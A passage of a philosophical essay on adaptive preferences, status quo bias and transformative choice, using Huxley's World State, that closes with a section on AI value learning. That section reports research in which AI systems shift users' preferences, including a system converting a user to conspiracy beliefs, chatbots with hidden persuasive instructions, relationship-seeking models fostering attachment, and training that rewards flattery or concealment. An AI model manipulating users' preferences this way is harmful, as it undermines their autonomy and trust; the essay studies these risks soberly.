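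He thought such examples might persuade someone that her resistance to the dreamworld came from bias. She could admit this and still choose to stay in the ordinary world. But she would then have no serious objection to the view that the dreamworld might be better for her descendants.

### What people choose

Philosophers have since tried reversed cases on other people. In 2010 Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that a man comes to their door, explains that their whole life so far has been a computer program, and offers to unplug them (*The Chronicle of Higher Education*). Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, reports that De Brigard gave each version of the story to 24 students. Only three wanted to leave the machine if they would wake up in a maximum-security prison, while half wanted to leave if they would wake up as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

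The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* presents the 13 per cent who chose reality in the prison version as the general result of reversing the case. This exaggerates the bias towards the familiar, because people have good reason to avoid prison. The Monaco version is better evidence, although it makes the machine the familiar option and so may bias people towards it.

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) looked for a case in which neither option was the status quo. He asked students to advise a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality, and had nearly all his best experiences in the machine. Boris must now choose one permanently, and he will not remember choosing. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) changed the story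 so that Boris would be equally happy either way.

| Experiment | Choice | People asked | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Enter Nozick's machine or stay in reality | 79 | 84% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine or wake up in prison | 24 | 13% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine or wake up rich in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Weijers | Boris, with the machine far more enjoyable | 77 | 45% |
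| Rowland | Boris, with both lives equally enjoyable | 81 | 90% |

Support for the machine rose by about 40 percentage points between Nozick's story and Weijers's version of Boris. Weijers attributes 16 of those points to removing distractions, 12 to making the choice for a stranger, and only 12 to splitting Boris's past equally. Status quo bias therefore seems to explain some of the resistance to Nozick's machine, but probably not most of it.

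The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Rowland did not let people answer that Boris's two lives were equally good. But Rowland asked everyone to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 who chose reality said it made no difference. A better objection is that Boris loses nothing by living in reality, so even someone who thought reality mattered only very slightly would choose it. Together, the two versions of the Boris case suggest that most people value reality, but that about half would give it up for a much more enjoyable life.

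Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven tested a case closer to soma by replacing the experience machine with a pill that makes people feel better without changing what they perceive. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the share who preferred the more pleasant option rose from 29 per cent with the machine to 53 per cent with the pill. People may therefore object less to artificial happiness when it leaves them in touch with the world.

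### Applying the test to the World State

To use the reversal test on the World State, an observer has to choose something that varies by degrees, such as how deeply people love each other and so how much they grieve. If she thinks a pill that made grief slightly milder would be a change for the worse, the test is whether she would welcome a small change the other way, towards fiercer love and longer mourning. The Savage probably would, and so passes, but many readers would not, and they would have to explain why people today happen to love and grieve by the right amount.

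Revulsion at the World State itself is easier to defend. Someone can reject both a life without attachments and a life of constant heartbreak because she thinks the best life lies somewhere between them, without knowing whether it would involve more or less heartbreak than ours. Bostrom and Ord accept that, for this reason, their test is less conclusive about very large changes. It therefore challenges people who oppose mild mood-improving drugs more strongly than people who oppose Huxley's whole society.

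The observer can also be tested with a double reversal. Suppose a virus makes grief unbearable, and doctors permanently dull everyone's grief back to its usual strength. When the virus dies out, people will mourn less than we do. A reader who would then want her old capacity for grief back does not simply favour leaving things alone, since that would take another change. But the test does not show whether she thinks mourning is part of loving someone or just misses the level she was used to.

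Mond's citizens would have similar trouble. Most would refuse to move towards our world, since family life disgusts them. They would probably also refuse to move further away from it, for example by giving up their lovers and games to spend all day on soma. But Mond can reply by citing the civil war in Cyprus and the failed experiment with extra leisure as evidence that his society already has about the right amounts of intelligence and free time. Few of Huxley's readers could cite a trial of either alternative to their own way of life.

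If an observer fails the test, her revulsion loses much of its value as evidence, because she might have felt it towards any unfamiliar society. The World State could still be as bad as she thinks, and other people might have good reasons for saying so. The double reversal test can support a particular change, but only by relying on the observer's own judgement that it would be wrong to undo that change.

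### A defence of attachment

Some attachment to the familiar may be reasonable. In Weijers's more recent surveys, 42 per cent of 140 Americans thought they should accept a permanent place in an experience machine. He asked another 101 people to imagine that all their family and friends had already entered their own machines and would be out of reach whatever they chose. In this group, 68 per cent thought they should accept. Concern for the people they would leave behind apparently explained much of the first group's reluctance, and few of us would call that concern a bias.

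The political philosopher G. A. Cohen, a socialist on questions of justice, defended a kind of conservatism in *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011). He argued that we have reason to keep valuable things that already exist, even when we could replace them with something somewhat better. Someone who would always make the exchange cares about the amount of value in the world, but not about the particular things that have it. Cohen also thought that people can reasonably cherish something because of its place in their own lives, as they do an old friend they wouldn't trade for a slightly wittier one.

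Jacob Nebel developed this idea in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (2015), arguing that preferring the status quo is sometimes fully rational. If rationality depends only on how a person's own attitudes fit together, it is hard to see why preferring existing things must be a mistake. If it depends on objective reasons, Cohen may have identified such a reason for preferring them.

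People who count the destruction of an existing good as a loss in itself have another reply to the reversal test. Suppose a town's old library is worth 100 on some scale, and destroying it would count as a further loss of 10. The town should refuse to replace it with a library worth 95 or 105, but should accept one worth 150. A person can therefore reject small changes in both directions without believing that the present state is a local optimum.

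Cohen's argument supports preserving only things that are valuable, so a critic still needs some way to identify them. Cohen did not use it to defend existing injustices. The argument also cannot show which of two societies is better. Our families and friendships give us a reason not to turn our society into the World State, even for a modest gain in happiness, but they do not show that people who never had families are worse off. The Betas have friends and favourite games too, and anyone who wanted to replace their society with a slightly better one would have to count the loss of those.

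## Choosing a change before it has changed the choosers

The government deciding whether to build the first hatchery has to choose while its members still hold the values that the hatchery would replace. Its planners can argue that the future inhabitants will be glad of it. That may be no reason to build it, even though the conditioning will probably make the prediction come true.

### "They will be glad of it"

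People often reason this way about their own lives, and often well. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, the philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009) describes an evening when she had to choose between seeing a film and working on an unfinished paper. She knew that if she worked she would be glad the next day, and concluded that she should work. She compares this with the case of a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby and knows that she will love the child and will not wish she had waited. By the same reasoning the girl should conceive now, but hardly anyone would advise it.

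One fault in the girl's argument is that it supports waiting equally well, because if she waits, she will have a different child in her twenties and be glad she had that one. Harman thinks this doesn't fully explain what is wrong with the argument, because people who expect to be glad either way usually conclude that both options are reasonable, and here one of them is not.

Asking which choice would make her gladder does not help either. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and is only just managing. A fifth would leave the whole family considerably worse off. If Mary has the baby, she will find it unbearable to think of the child not existing, but if she decides against it, she will feel only mildly satisfied at having been sensible. She would be gladder of the worse choice, because prudence produces weaker feelings than love. This is a problem for Parfit's suggestion that the best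 life is the one that fulfils the strongest preferences you would have in it.

Harman traces the mistake to a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. According to this principle, you should have a preference now if you reasonably expect to have it later, it will be reasonable then, and you will be no worse informed and no worse a judge. A similar principle is plausible for beliefs, because beliefs always aim at the truth and the truth does not change. But coming to love someone can change what it is reasonable to prefer. The mother of a grown son may reasonably prefer the world that contains him, even if she thinks her life would have gone better if she had waited to have a child. Before she conceives, she does not love him and so does not have that reason.

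Harman therefore treats expected gladness as evidence that a choice is right, not as what makes it right. Finishing the paper is the better option, which is why she should do it and why she would be glad she did. Expected gladness is weak evidence if it would be unreasonable or would rest on misleading information. The same is true if it would come from attachment to someone, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. A Beta cannot identify with the daughter she would have been in a family, and she is fond of the friends the hatchery gave her, so her expected gladness gives the planners little evidence that their choice is right.

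The planners are also choosing for other people. In *Transforming Others*, Howard (2015) retells a story about an old French circus clown whose father broke his legs when he was a boy to make him walk comically. The clown blessed his father for it. Howard thinks the father was obviously wrong, even if he could have predicted the gratitude. She thinks he should have compared his son's attitudes in all the relevant futures, instead of considering only the one in which he went ahead.

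Howard and Harman disagree about another case, in which parents decide against a cochlear implant for their deaf baby because they expect to be glad of the adult he becomes. Harman assumes that it is worse to be deaf, and therefore that the parents choose wrongly. Howard thinks that this assumption needs much more argument, and that the parents may be making the right decision for a bad reason.

Howard's comparison would decide some cases, such as a change that people would regret if they went through it and would not miss if they didn't. It may produce a tie for the hatchery, because a Beta would be glad of her conditioning and a child raised in a family would be glad to have escaped it.

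### Why people affirm what they should not have done

The philosopher R. Jay Wallace explains how people come to be glad of things that nobody should have chosen. In *Précis of The View from Here* (Wallace, 2016), he argues that loving someone commits you to affirming whatever had to happen for that person to exist, by which he means preferring that it happened. A young mother who loves her child cannot wholly regret having conceived so early, but her love does not justify the decision in retrospect.

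Wallace calls this the affirmation dynamic, and he thinks it applies widely. People whose lives revolve around expensive pursuits are committed to affirming the unjust social conditions that made those pursuits possible. He concludes that, for all anyone knows, people who love their families are committed to affirming atrocities without which their relatives would never have been born. He calls this conclusion a modest form of nihilism.

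This last step is hard to accept, but less so if there is more than one kind of regret. Harman distinguishes wishing, all things considered, that something had not happened from recognising that there was something bad about it. Someone whose grandparents met as refugees can recognise that there was something bad about the war without wishing, on balance, that it had not happened. Wallace's narrower claim, that being unable to wish a thing undone does not show it was right to do it, does not depend on how far the dynamic spreads.

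This applies to Huxley's readers as well as to his Betas. Few people in Britain today would exist if factories had not drawn their ancestors into towns, so modern Britons' gladness about the Industrial Revolution is weak evidence that it was worth starting.

### The Industrial Revolution

Elster used that example to ask whether the wants a change creates can justify that change. He compared pre-industrial life, industrial society as it was, and a possible society in which people had more of the benefits of industry. He assumed for the sake of argument that industrialisation made people richer but increased their wants faster than their wealth. The table gives invented figures that fit his assumptions.

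| Total satisfaction | With pre-industrial wants | With industrial wants |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-industrial life | 100 | 40 |
| Industrial society | 70 | 80 |
| Richer industrial society | 60 | 120 |

People already had the best of the three, judged by their old wants. With their new wants, they would refuse to go back, since 80 is more than 40, and they would like to go further. They can be sincerely glad of the change even though their satisfaction has fallen from 100 to 80, because they are comparing industrial society with a pre-industrial life lived with industrial wants, which is worth 40 and which their ancestors never had to endure.

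If we look only at how people rank the three societies, we cannot recommend any of them, because the rankings differ between the two sets of wants. If we add up satisfaction instead, we have to conclude that the Industrial Revolution was a mistake. Elster rejected both answers. He thought that people before industrialisation were content partly because they had adapted to having little, and that losing this kind of contentment made them more autonomous. He agreed with Friedrich Engels that their old life, however cosy, was unworthy of human beings. On his account, the new wants matter because people who had them no longer limited their hopes to what they could get, not because those people approved of the change.

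Elster admitted a gap in this argument. People may have been frustrated because they wanted more, or because they wrongly expected to get it. He cited a study of American soldiers that found more frustration about promotion in the branches where promotion was more likely. One explanation is that their good chances had made the soldiers too hopeful. A utilitarian could discount frustration that comes from false hopes, and argue that industrialisation would have left people more satisfied without it. Elster doubted this but did not think he had refuted it.

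The planners of a hatchery propose the opposite exchange, a gain in satisfaction for a loss of autonomy. If Elster is right, greater satisfaction is not enough to justify the exchange. But no Beta will ever tell the planners that autonomy is worth more, so they have to decide that for themselves.

### Choices that change the chooser

In giving his figures, Elster assumes that someone can compare the old life with the new. The American philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some choices do not allow this. An experience may teach you something you could not have learned any other way, as tasting a durian for the first time does. It may also change what you care about most. Paul calls an experience transformative if it does both, and thinks that having a child often does.

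Paul's most memorable example is a single chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all done it, and they say that they love it and that no human could understand. Under the usual theory of rational choice, you should estimate how much you would value each outcome. But you cannot imagine life as a vampire, and you would value different things once you were one. The bite may have caused your friends' enthusiasm. Paul suggested that you could still choose rationally by asking whether you want to discover what the new life is like and who you would become.

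Choosing an experience to discover what it is like makes more sense for parenthood than for hatcheries, because the people who build a hatchery are not the ones who will find out what it is like to be a Beta. Curiosity would also be as good a reason to try heroin as to have a child. Some good reasons do not depend on knowing what an experience is like. You might refuse to become a vampire because vampires kill people, and the planners might refuse to build a hatchery because they know it would damage the brains of Epsilons.

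In 2018 the philosopher Rosa Terlazzo applied the idea of transformation to adaptive preferences. She argued that such a preference can be objectionable before a person acquires it, yet good for her once she has it. Suppose a woman who wanted a career marries into a strict household and after some years cares most about serving it. Serving the household may now be better than the career for the person she has become, but her earlier self was still harmed because she did not choose the transformation. An outsider can therefore try to prevent such changes without telling women who have already changed that their lives are bad.

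Terlazzo's argument would fit an adult immigrant whom Mond had reconditioned, but it fits a Beta less well because she had no earlier self with other plans.

### Weighing present values against later ones

*The Desire Machine* considers two simple rules about whose values should decide whether to make a change, and finds that neither works. If people judge a change by the desires they have beforehand, they will reject almost any change, because someone who stops wanting a thing will also stop trying to bring it about. By this rule we should never have given up our childhood ambitions. If people judge by the desires they will have afterwards, they should acquire desires that are easy to satisfy, and the easiest are desires for whatever is going to happen anyway. The machine in the title gives people those desires, as Zinke's preference adjustment machine does, so they never again have a reason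 to do anything.

The British philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed a compromise in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He treats a person's selves at different times rather like members of a group who disagree, and combines their values in a weighted average. Suppose that a change is worth −10 by your present values and +15 by the values you would have later:

- With equal weights, the result is 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 15 = +2.5, so you should accept the change.
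- With a weight of 0.7 on your present values and 0.3 on the later ones, it is 0.7 × (−10) + 0.3 × 15 = −2.5, so you should refuse.

The two sides balance when present values get a weight of 0.6. The arithmetic also requires both selves to measure value on the same scale, which is doubtful if the change would make your feelings more intense.

The calculation doesn't determine the weights. They could depend on how long each set of values will last, but then a young person should accept almost any permanent change that her later self will like. They could depend on how closely the later self resembles the present one, which would guard against drastic changes but give the least say to whoever had changed most. You could choose the weights according to how much you care about your later self, but then your present values decide everything after all. If each person in a society had an equal vote,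 a planner could win by creating enough Betas.

Another difficulty is that the change itself produces some of the values being averaged. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, you would refuse a change that your later self values at +15, but accept it if conditioning could raise that figure above about 23.3. As with Glover's controller, an engineer who can make people glad enough will get his way if later values have any fixed weight. A limit on how much gladness counts would stop him, but someone would have to justify the limit.

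The calculation also leaves out the people who will exist if the change does not happen. Their values will probably be close to present ones, so they might also rate the change at −10. Anyone who counts only the +15 makes the same mistake as the clown's father.

A more promising approach is to let the weight given to later values depend on how they would arise. If people would come to value a new life by learning what it is like, their approval is evidence in its favour, and those deciding now have reason to defer to it. But if people would approve whatever the life was like, their approval deserves no weight in deciding whether to create them.

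*The Desire Machine* instead proposes that a satisfied desire does you more good the more fitting it is, meaning the more its object deserves to be wanted. People who leave the machine want every injustice that occurs, and on this view getting what they want does them little or no good. This standard does not depend on what people want, although it can vary between creatures, since dog food is fitting for a dog to want. Mond could reply that factory work is just as fitting for a Delta. A critic would then have to explain what is fitting for someone to want when their nature was designed to suit a job.

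### Change by small steps

Societies are more likely to approve a pill that makes grief a little milder, and a stronger one some years later, than to vote on becoming the World State. Glover warned that a series of steps, each acceptable to the people who take it, can lead to a world that nobody would have chosen at the start. Each step can change the values by which people judge the next. Weights based on resemblance offer little protection against this, because people always resemble those who come one step after them.

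Elster repeats an example from the German economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker in which small steps ruin a man who wants more of whatever he has least of. Suppose the man starts with 4 loaves of bread and 12 bottles of wine a week (the figures here keep Elster's proportions). He is short of bread, so he gladly exchanges this for 6 loaves and 4 bottles. Now he is short of wine, so he accepts 2 loaves and 6 bottles, then 3 loaves and 2 bottles, and then 1 loaf and 3 bottles. He has welcomed every exchange, but he now has a quarter of what he started with. If someone then offers him the original 4 loaves and 12 bottles, he will accept that too, and the same exchanges can begin again.

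Von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, sets out when such circles can occur. He uses "adaptive" in a special sense, calling preferences adaptive if a person who prefers a change beforehand still prefers it once she has got used to the result. Someone in Berlin who would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris after settling there. Preferences that never change also meet this definition. Those of the man with the bread and wine do not, because as soon as he has 6 loaves and 4 bottles he would rather have his 4 loaves and 12 bottles back.

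Von Weizsäcker calls a series of changes an improving sequence if people prefer each new state to the one before, judging by the preferences they have at the time. The summary of his later article *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (2014) states his main result without qualification: improving sequences never go in circles if and only if preferences are adaptive. The longer paper shows that this is not true of every set of adaptive preferences. It gives an example with three states:

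| People used to | Their ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| A | B, A, C |
| B | C, B, A |
| C | A, C, B |

People in A prefer B, and after moving there they still prefer B to A. The same is true of the moves from B to C and from C to A. These preferences are adaptive, but people who act on them keep returning to A.

To exclude such cases, von Weizsäcker treats each state as a basket containing some amount of each good. He assumes that a small change in a basket or in someone's tastes never suddenly reverses a clear preference, and that more of a good is always better. He also assumes that if two people with different tastes each draw a line through all the baskets they consider exactly as good as a given basket, the lines either coincide or meet only at that basket. When there are more than two goods, he adds that if people can get from x to z through a series of improvements that passes through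 y, they can also do so through one that passes through some mixture of x and z. Under these assumptions, adaptive preferences rule out circles.

The proof in the other direction keeps the first two assumptions and adds the assumption that what people buy with a given budget eventually settles on the same basket, whatever tastes they started with. Both proofs also assume that only a person's own past consumption affects her tastes.

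These assumptions are reasonable for bread and wine, but less so for ways of life. There may be no continuous range between having parents and being grown in a bottle, and more of a thing is not always better. Mond's engineers also shape tastes before people have consumed anything.

### Where a route without circles can lead

Where the assumptions hold, von Weizsäcker can give every basket a number, such that an improving sequence leads from one basket to another only if the second has the higher number. It is tempting to read these numbers as a measure of how good the baskets are. A second example with three states shows why this would be a mistake:

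| People used to | Their ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Grief as it is now | Milder grief, grief as it is now, no attachments |
| Milder grief | No attachments, milder grief, grief as it is now |
| No attachments | No attachments, milder grief, grief as it is now |

People move from the first state to the second and then to the third. They prefer each move beforehand and are still pleased with it afterwards, so their preferences are adaptive. There is no circle, because nobody wants to leave the third state. But the people who started the process thought that a life without attachments would be worse than the life they had, and nothing in the table shows that they were wrong. The example would be equally free of circles if it ran the other way, from a life without attachments to one of deep love and grief, so the absence of a circle does not show that the final state is better than the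 first.

The economist Christoph Vanberg made a similar criticism in *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, a reply to von Weizsäcker. Von Weizsäcker discusses a case of this kind and suggests that the last state may in a sense be better than the first. Vanberg thinks this relies on an unstated axiom that lets an economist call the end of an improving sequence better than its beginning, even though the people at the beginning disagree. If the economist is right and they are wrong, a government might feel entitled to force them straight to the end, as parents force a child to learn the piano. Von Weizsäcker meant his theory as a defence of free choice, so this would be an odd result.

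Von Weizsäcker states a related axiom, that people would rather follow an improving sequence than stay where they are, provided they expect never to go in a circle. Vanberg finds this plausible for learning the piano but not for taking up drink or tobacco. It is also doubtful in the example about grief. Someone who can foresee both steps at the start knows that accepting milder grief will lead to a life without attachments. She is choosing between that life and her own, and she prefers her own, so she should refuse a pill she would otherwise have liked.

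Von Weizsäcker is more hopeful about markets. Because people grow attached to what they have, he expects democratic majorities to vote for stagnation. But entrepreneurs can introduce products that most people would have voted against, and he takes people's later purchases as evidence that they have come to approve. This is the "they will be glad of it" argument again. Such evidence can mislead, as it does with the students who used TikTok but would have paid for everyone to leave it.

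### Stopping part of the way

The woman in the example could safely accept milder grief if she were sure of stopping there. She could try what Elster calls precommitment, which means deliberately restricting your own later options. Some couples marry partly to stop themselves from separating on a whim. A parliament could likewise permit the milder pill and ban the stronger one. But its successors will have grown used to milder grief and will want to repeal the ban. The ban would last only if it bound people who no longer saw any point in it, and Mond restricts his citizens in much the same way when he locks up their books.

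A restriction can also shape the preferences it was meant to protect. Elster noted that some couples refuse to marry so they can be sure they are not staying in love merely because they cannot leave.

He also considered the opposite policy, which is to let people try new ways of living without committing themselves. Children who spent every second year in the countryside would make a better-informed choice between country and city, but he thought they would have less character. A government could run such a trial with a pill for grief whose effects wear off, but not with a hatchery, because nobody can be made a Beta for a year and then changed back.

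## AI systems that learn preferences and also change them

Value learning is the attempt to have an AI system infer what people want or value and act on it. Designers usually collect people's clicks, choices or ratings and train the system to do more of whatever earns approval, rather than writing down what would count as a good result. Like Glover's utopian planners, such a system can raise its score by changing either the world or the people, and it can change the people without anyone intending it. If some behaviour happens to make users easier to please, their approval rises and training reinforces the behaviour.

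### Five days with an assistant

Suppose an assistant picks a user's entertainment for five days. If it leaves her tastes alone, she gets 6 units of satisfaction a day, or 30 in all. It could instead spend the first day on material that gives her no satisfaction but shifts her tastes. Each of the other four days would then be worth 10 units judged by her new tastes, but only 2 judged by her old ones.

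| Scored by | Tastes left alone | Tastes shifted on day one |
|---|---|---|
| The tastes she has at the time | 5 × 6 = 30 | 0 + 4 × 10 = 40 |
| The tastes she started with | 5 × 6 = 30 | 0 + 4 × 2 = 8 |

Scoring by the user's current tastes favours the shift, while scoring by her original tastes forbids it. Forbidding it seems safer if the new taste is for videos that make her angry. But the same figures also fit a user who spends a tedious first day learning the rules of chess and then enjoys playing for the rest of the week. Scoring by original tastes would forbid that change too, even if she welcomed it.

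The better choice also depends on the number of days counted. By current tastes, the shift scores 10 over two days, against 12 for leaving her alone, but 20 against 18 over three days. If its designers scored it over two days, the assistant would do better to leave her alone, but over three days it would do better to make the shift.

### A model of changing preferences

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put this problem into mathematical form. Researchers often model an AI system's decisions as a Markov decision process, which consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the system can take, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. The system's task is to collect as much reward as possible over a number of steps called the horizon. Carroll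 and colleagues add the person's cognitive state to this model. It covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can change it. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, so a single step can have several scores, and someone has to decide which one to use.

In one example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. The first time it does so is worth −100 by his original preferences, but it turns him into a believer, and each further step is worth +100 by a believer's preferences. If designers score every step by Bob's preferences at the time, the best policy over three or more steps is to convert him. Bob would originally want the system never to show him this material, but once converted he would want it always to. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous when, as here, no policy is best by every set of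 preferences the person could come to have. They add that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence look desirable, as chess does in the five-day example.

They compared eight criteria for choosing a policy. The table applies each to the five-day example, assuming the first day is worth 0 by either set of tastes and that the user's tastes would have stayed the same without the assistant.

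| Criterion | Result in the example | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time: score each day by that day's tastes | Shift (40 against 30) | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final: score every day by the tastes she ends with | Shift (40 against 30) | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial: score every day by the tastes she starts with | No shift (8 against 30) | Can lock people into their old preferences |
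| Natural shifts: score by the tastes she would have had without the system | No shift (8 against 30) | Gives no credit for improving on those tastes |
| Constrained real-time: score by current tastes but allow no influence on them | No shift | May leave the system little to do |
| Myopic: score only the next step | No shift (0 against 6) | Allows influence that pays at once |
| Privileged: score by one set of tastes that someone judges correct | Depends on the set | Someone has to choose the set |
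| ParetoUD: require a result at least as good as doing nothing by every set of tastes she could have | No shift (8 against 30) | Often permits only doing nothing |

Scoring an AI system by people's initial preferences can create an incentive to change them, even though it seems to remove any such incentive. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit about Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant scored by that ambition would push him into a poet's life. He would then hate that life, but the assistant would keep encouraging him to pursue it because he had originally wanted it.

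Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem either. A clickbait headline gets a click today and makes the reader trust the site less tomorrow, so planning further ahead removes the incentive to use it. But planning further ahead also makes it worthwhile to convert Bob.

Some existing systems use criteria similar to the riskier ones. Recommender systems that learn from clicks score each step by what the user wants at that moment. Many chatbot developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare finished answers and training favours the ones they choose. Carroll and colleagues liken this to scoring by final preferences. This kind of training can reward flattery or concealment.

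Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, protects every self a person might become, but in Bob's case it allows the system only to do nothing. They concluded that designers must either accept very cautious systems or make a contestable judgement about which kinds of influence are legitimate. Better data would not remove this choice, because the model already assumes that the system knows people's preferences and how they change. They were still cautiously optimistic, because people manage, without a theory of how to do it, to help friends whose values are changing.

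### What conversations with AI do to preferences

People's stated preferences change even when no AI system is influencing them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people, in three to five sessions each, which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. When the same pair came up again, people changed their answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, depending on the pair. Some seemed to have simplified the way they decided, while others seemed to answer partly at random. Researchers therefore need a comparison group before they can attribute a change to AI, and designers of value-learning systems need some way to distinguish real changes in preference from random answers.

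A chatbot can affect which values people emphasise even when it takes no side. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Before writing about one dilemma, some talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to support their reasoning without recommending a decision. The rest read a fixed set of considerations drawn from the same models. Right afterwards, the chatbot users gave personal values, such as success, more weight relative to social values than the readers did. The difference was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the chatbot. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average chatbot user was more focused on personal values than about 64 to 69 per cent of the readers. The difference had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which everyone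 handled without AI.

The effects of deliberate persuasion may last longer. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people in Hong Kong rate the immorality of acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed badly, on a nine-point scale. Participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to push high ratings down and low ratings up.

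| Direction of persuasion | People | Before | Just after | Two weeks later | Immediate effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More lenient | 47 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 | 0.83 |
| Stricter | 26 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 1.58 |

Ratings of the acts that people discussed with a neutral chatbot did not change significantly. Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, so many of them may not have noticed the persuasion. Some of the change might have happened without persuasion, because the persuasive chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme answers tend to drift when people answer a second time. The neutral cases are a weak check on this because their ratings already averaged about 5.5, near the middle. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out.

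Persuasion can also leave people better informed. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites an experiment in which short conversations with an AI system reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 20 per cent, for at least two months. This is the reverse of Bob's case, and a rule against all influence would prevent this kind of persuasion too.

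Two other experiments measured whether people come to want AI itself. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a language model's internal activity to vary how strongly it sought a relationship with its user. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with different versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the versions that avoided relationships. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Yet over the month people felt more attached to the relationship-seeking versions. Their sadness when conversations ended was about 6 points higher, and they became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues found no discernible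 benefit to participants' psychological or social health.

This resembles, in a much milder form, Parfit's addictive drug, which gives people a strong desire but no pleasure. A company that tested such a model in single conversations would overestimate how much people would like it over time, and one that counted return visits might record a success even as people liked it less. Appeal and attachment were both greatest at moderate relationship-seeking settings. The median commercial model released in 2025 scored 0.28 on a scale from 0 (the unadjusted model) to 1 (the strongest relationship-seeking version), so the experiment was not testing behaviour far outside that of existing products.

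In two of the studies in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), 944 people said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI system. The researchers then randomly assigned them one or the other to talk to for five minutes. People rated the AI's support as better than a human's only if they had chosen AI. But whatever they had chosen, talking to AI made them more willing to choose it next time. In a further study with OpenAI, 981 people had daily conversations with an AI system for 28 days. Personal conversations shifted their preferences towards AI and away from humans, while impersonal ones did not.

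Participants may have learned that an AI system was more helpful than they had expected, or they may only have got used to it. Elster's test would be to see which they preferred after some months without AI.

### Limits on freezing and on shifting

An assistant that faithfully serves the values people already have may stop them from changing. Tomašev and his co-authors, who work at Google DeepMind, modelled this danger mathematically. Their model contains a user's values, the assistant's picture of those values, and the values that would suit her society best, which drift over time. At each step she moves partly towards what suits her society and partly towards the assistant's picture. That picture is out of date because it averages what she valued before. In the simplest version, with a steady drift, her distance behind society settles at

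drift per step × (a + l) ÷ (l × w)

where *a* is the strength of the assistant's pull, *l* is how fast it updates its picture, and *w* is how fast she learns from society. With the paper's default settings (*a* = 0.1, *l* = 0.1, *w* = 0.05) she is 40 steps' worth of drift behind. Without the assistant's pull she would be 20 behind, so the assistant doubles the lag. Doubling the speed at which it updates brings the figure down to 30.

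Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose that an assistant's pull should weaken when its user has fallen behind. They link this to Pettigrew's weights, because a system that learns only from past preferences gives a person's future selves no weight. These results come from algebra and simulation rather than studies of real users, so they show only what could happen under the model's assumptions.

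The model also treats fitting in with society as a benefit, and in Mond's London the values that fit best are Mond's. By this measure, an assistant that kept reminding Helmholtz of his old ambitions would be harming him. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting some social changes may be a moral necessity, but the model includes no way to tell when it is.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from Carroll's model and argue that ParetoUD is too cautious, because influence is unavoidable and often harmless. They would let a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being within five constraints:

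- **Inner coherence:** it should not set her passing wants, practical goals, commitments and values against one another.
- **Reflective endorsement:** she should not look back, with the preferences she ends up with, and wish things had gone differently.
- **Bounded influence:** her preferences should not move too far or too fast from where they would have gone under some baseline.
- **Epistemic integrity:** it should not make the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate.
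- **Empowerment:** when it is unclear what she wants, it should keep her options open.

A competent Mond would easily satisfy the first two constraints, because his engineers aim for citizens with no inner conflicts and no regrets. Bounded influence would restrict him more. It limits each shift and also sets a budget for the total, so a designer can't avoid it by taking many small steps. The total is the sum of the person's distances from the baseline at every step, so a lasting change keeps using up the budget. If the budget is 10, a single shift of 2 units that persists uses all of it in five steps and exceeds it on the sixth.

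That would stop a slow slide into the World State, but it could also stop someone from developing a lasting love of chess. Kanwal and Tran allow the baseline to vary with the setting, and suggest that an educational system might be compared with a human tutor instead of with no teaching at all. Someone would then have to choose the baseline, and Mond would choose the usual upbringing in his hatcheries. Kanwal and Tran do not specify the baselines or limits, and say that setting them requires moral commitments as well as evidence.

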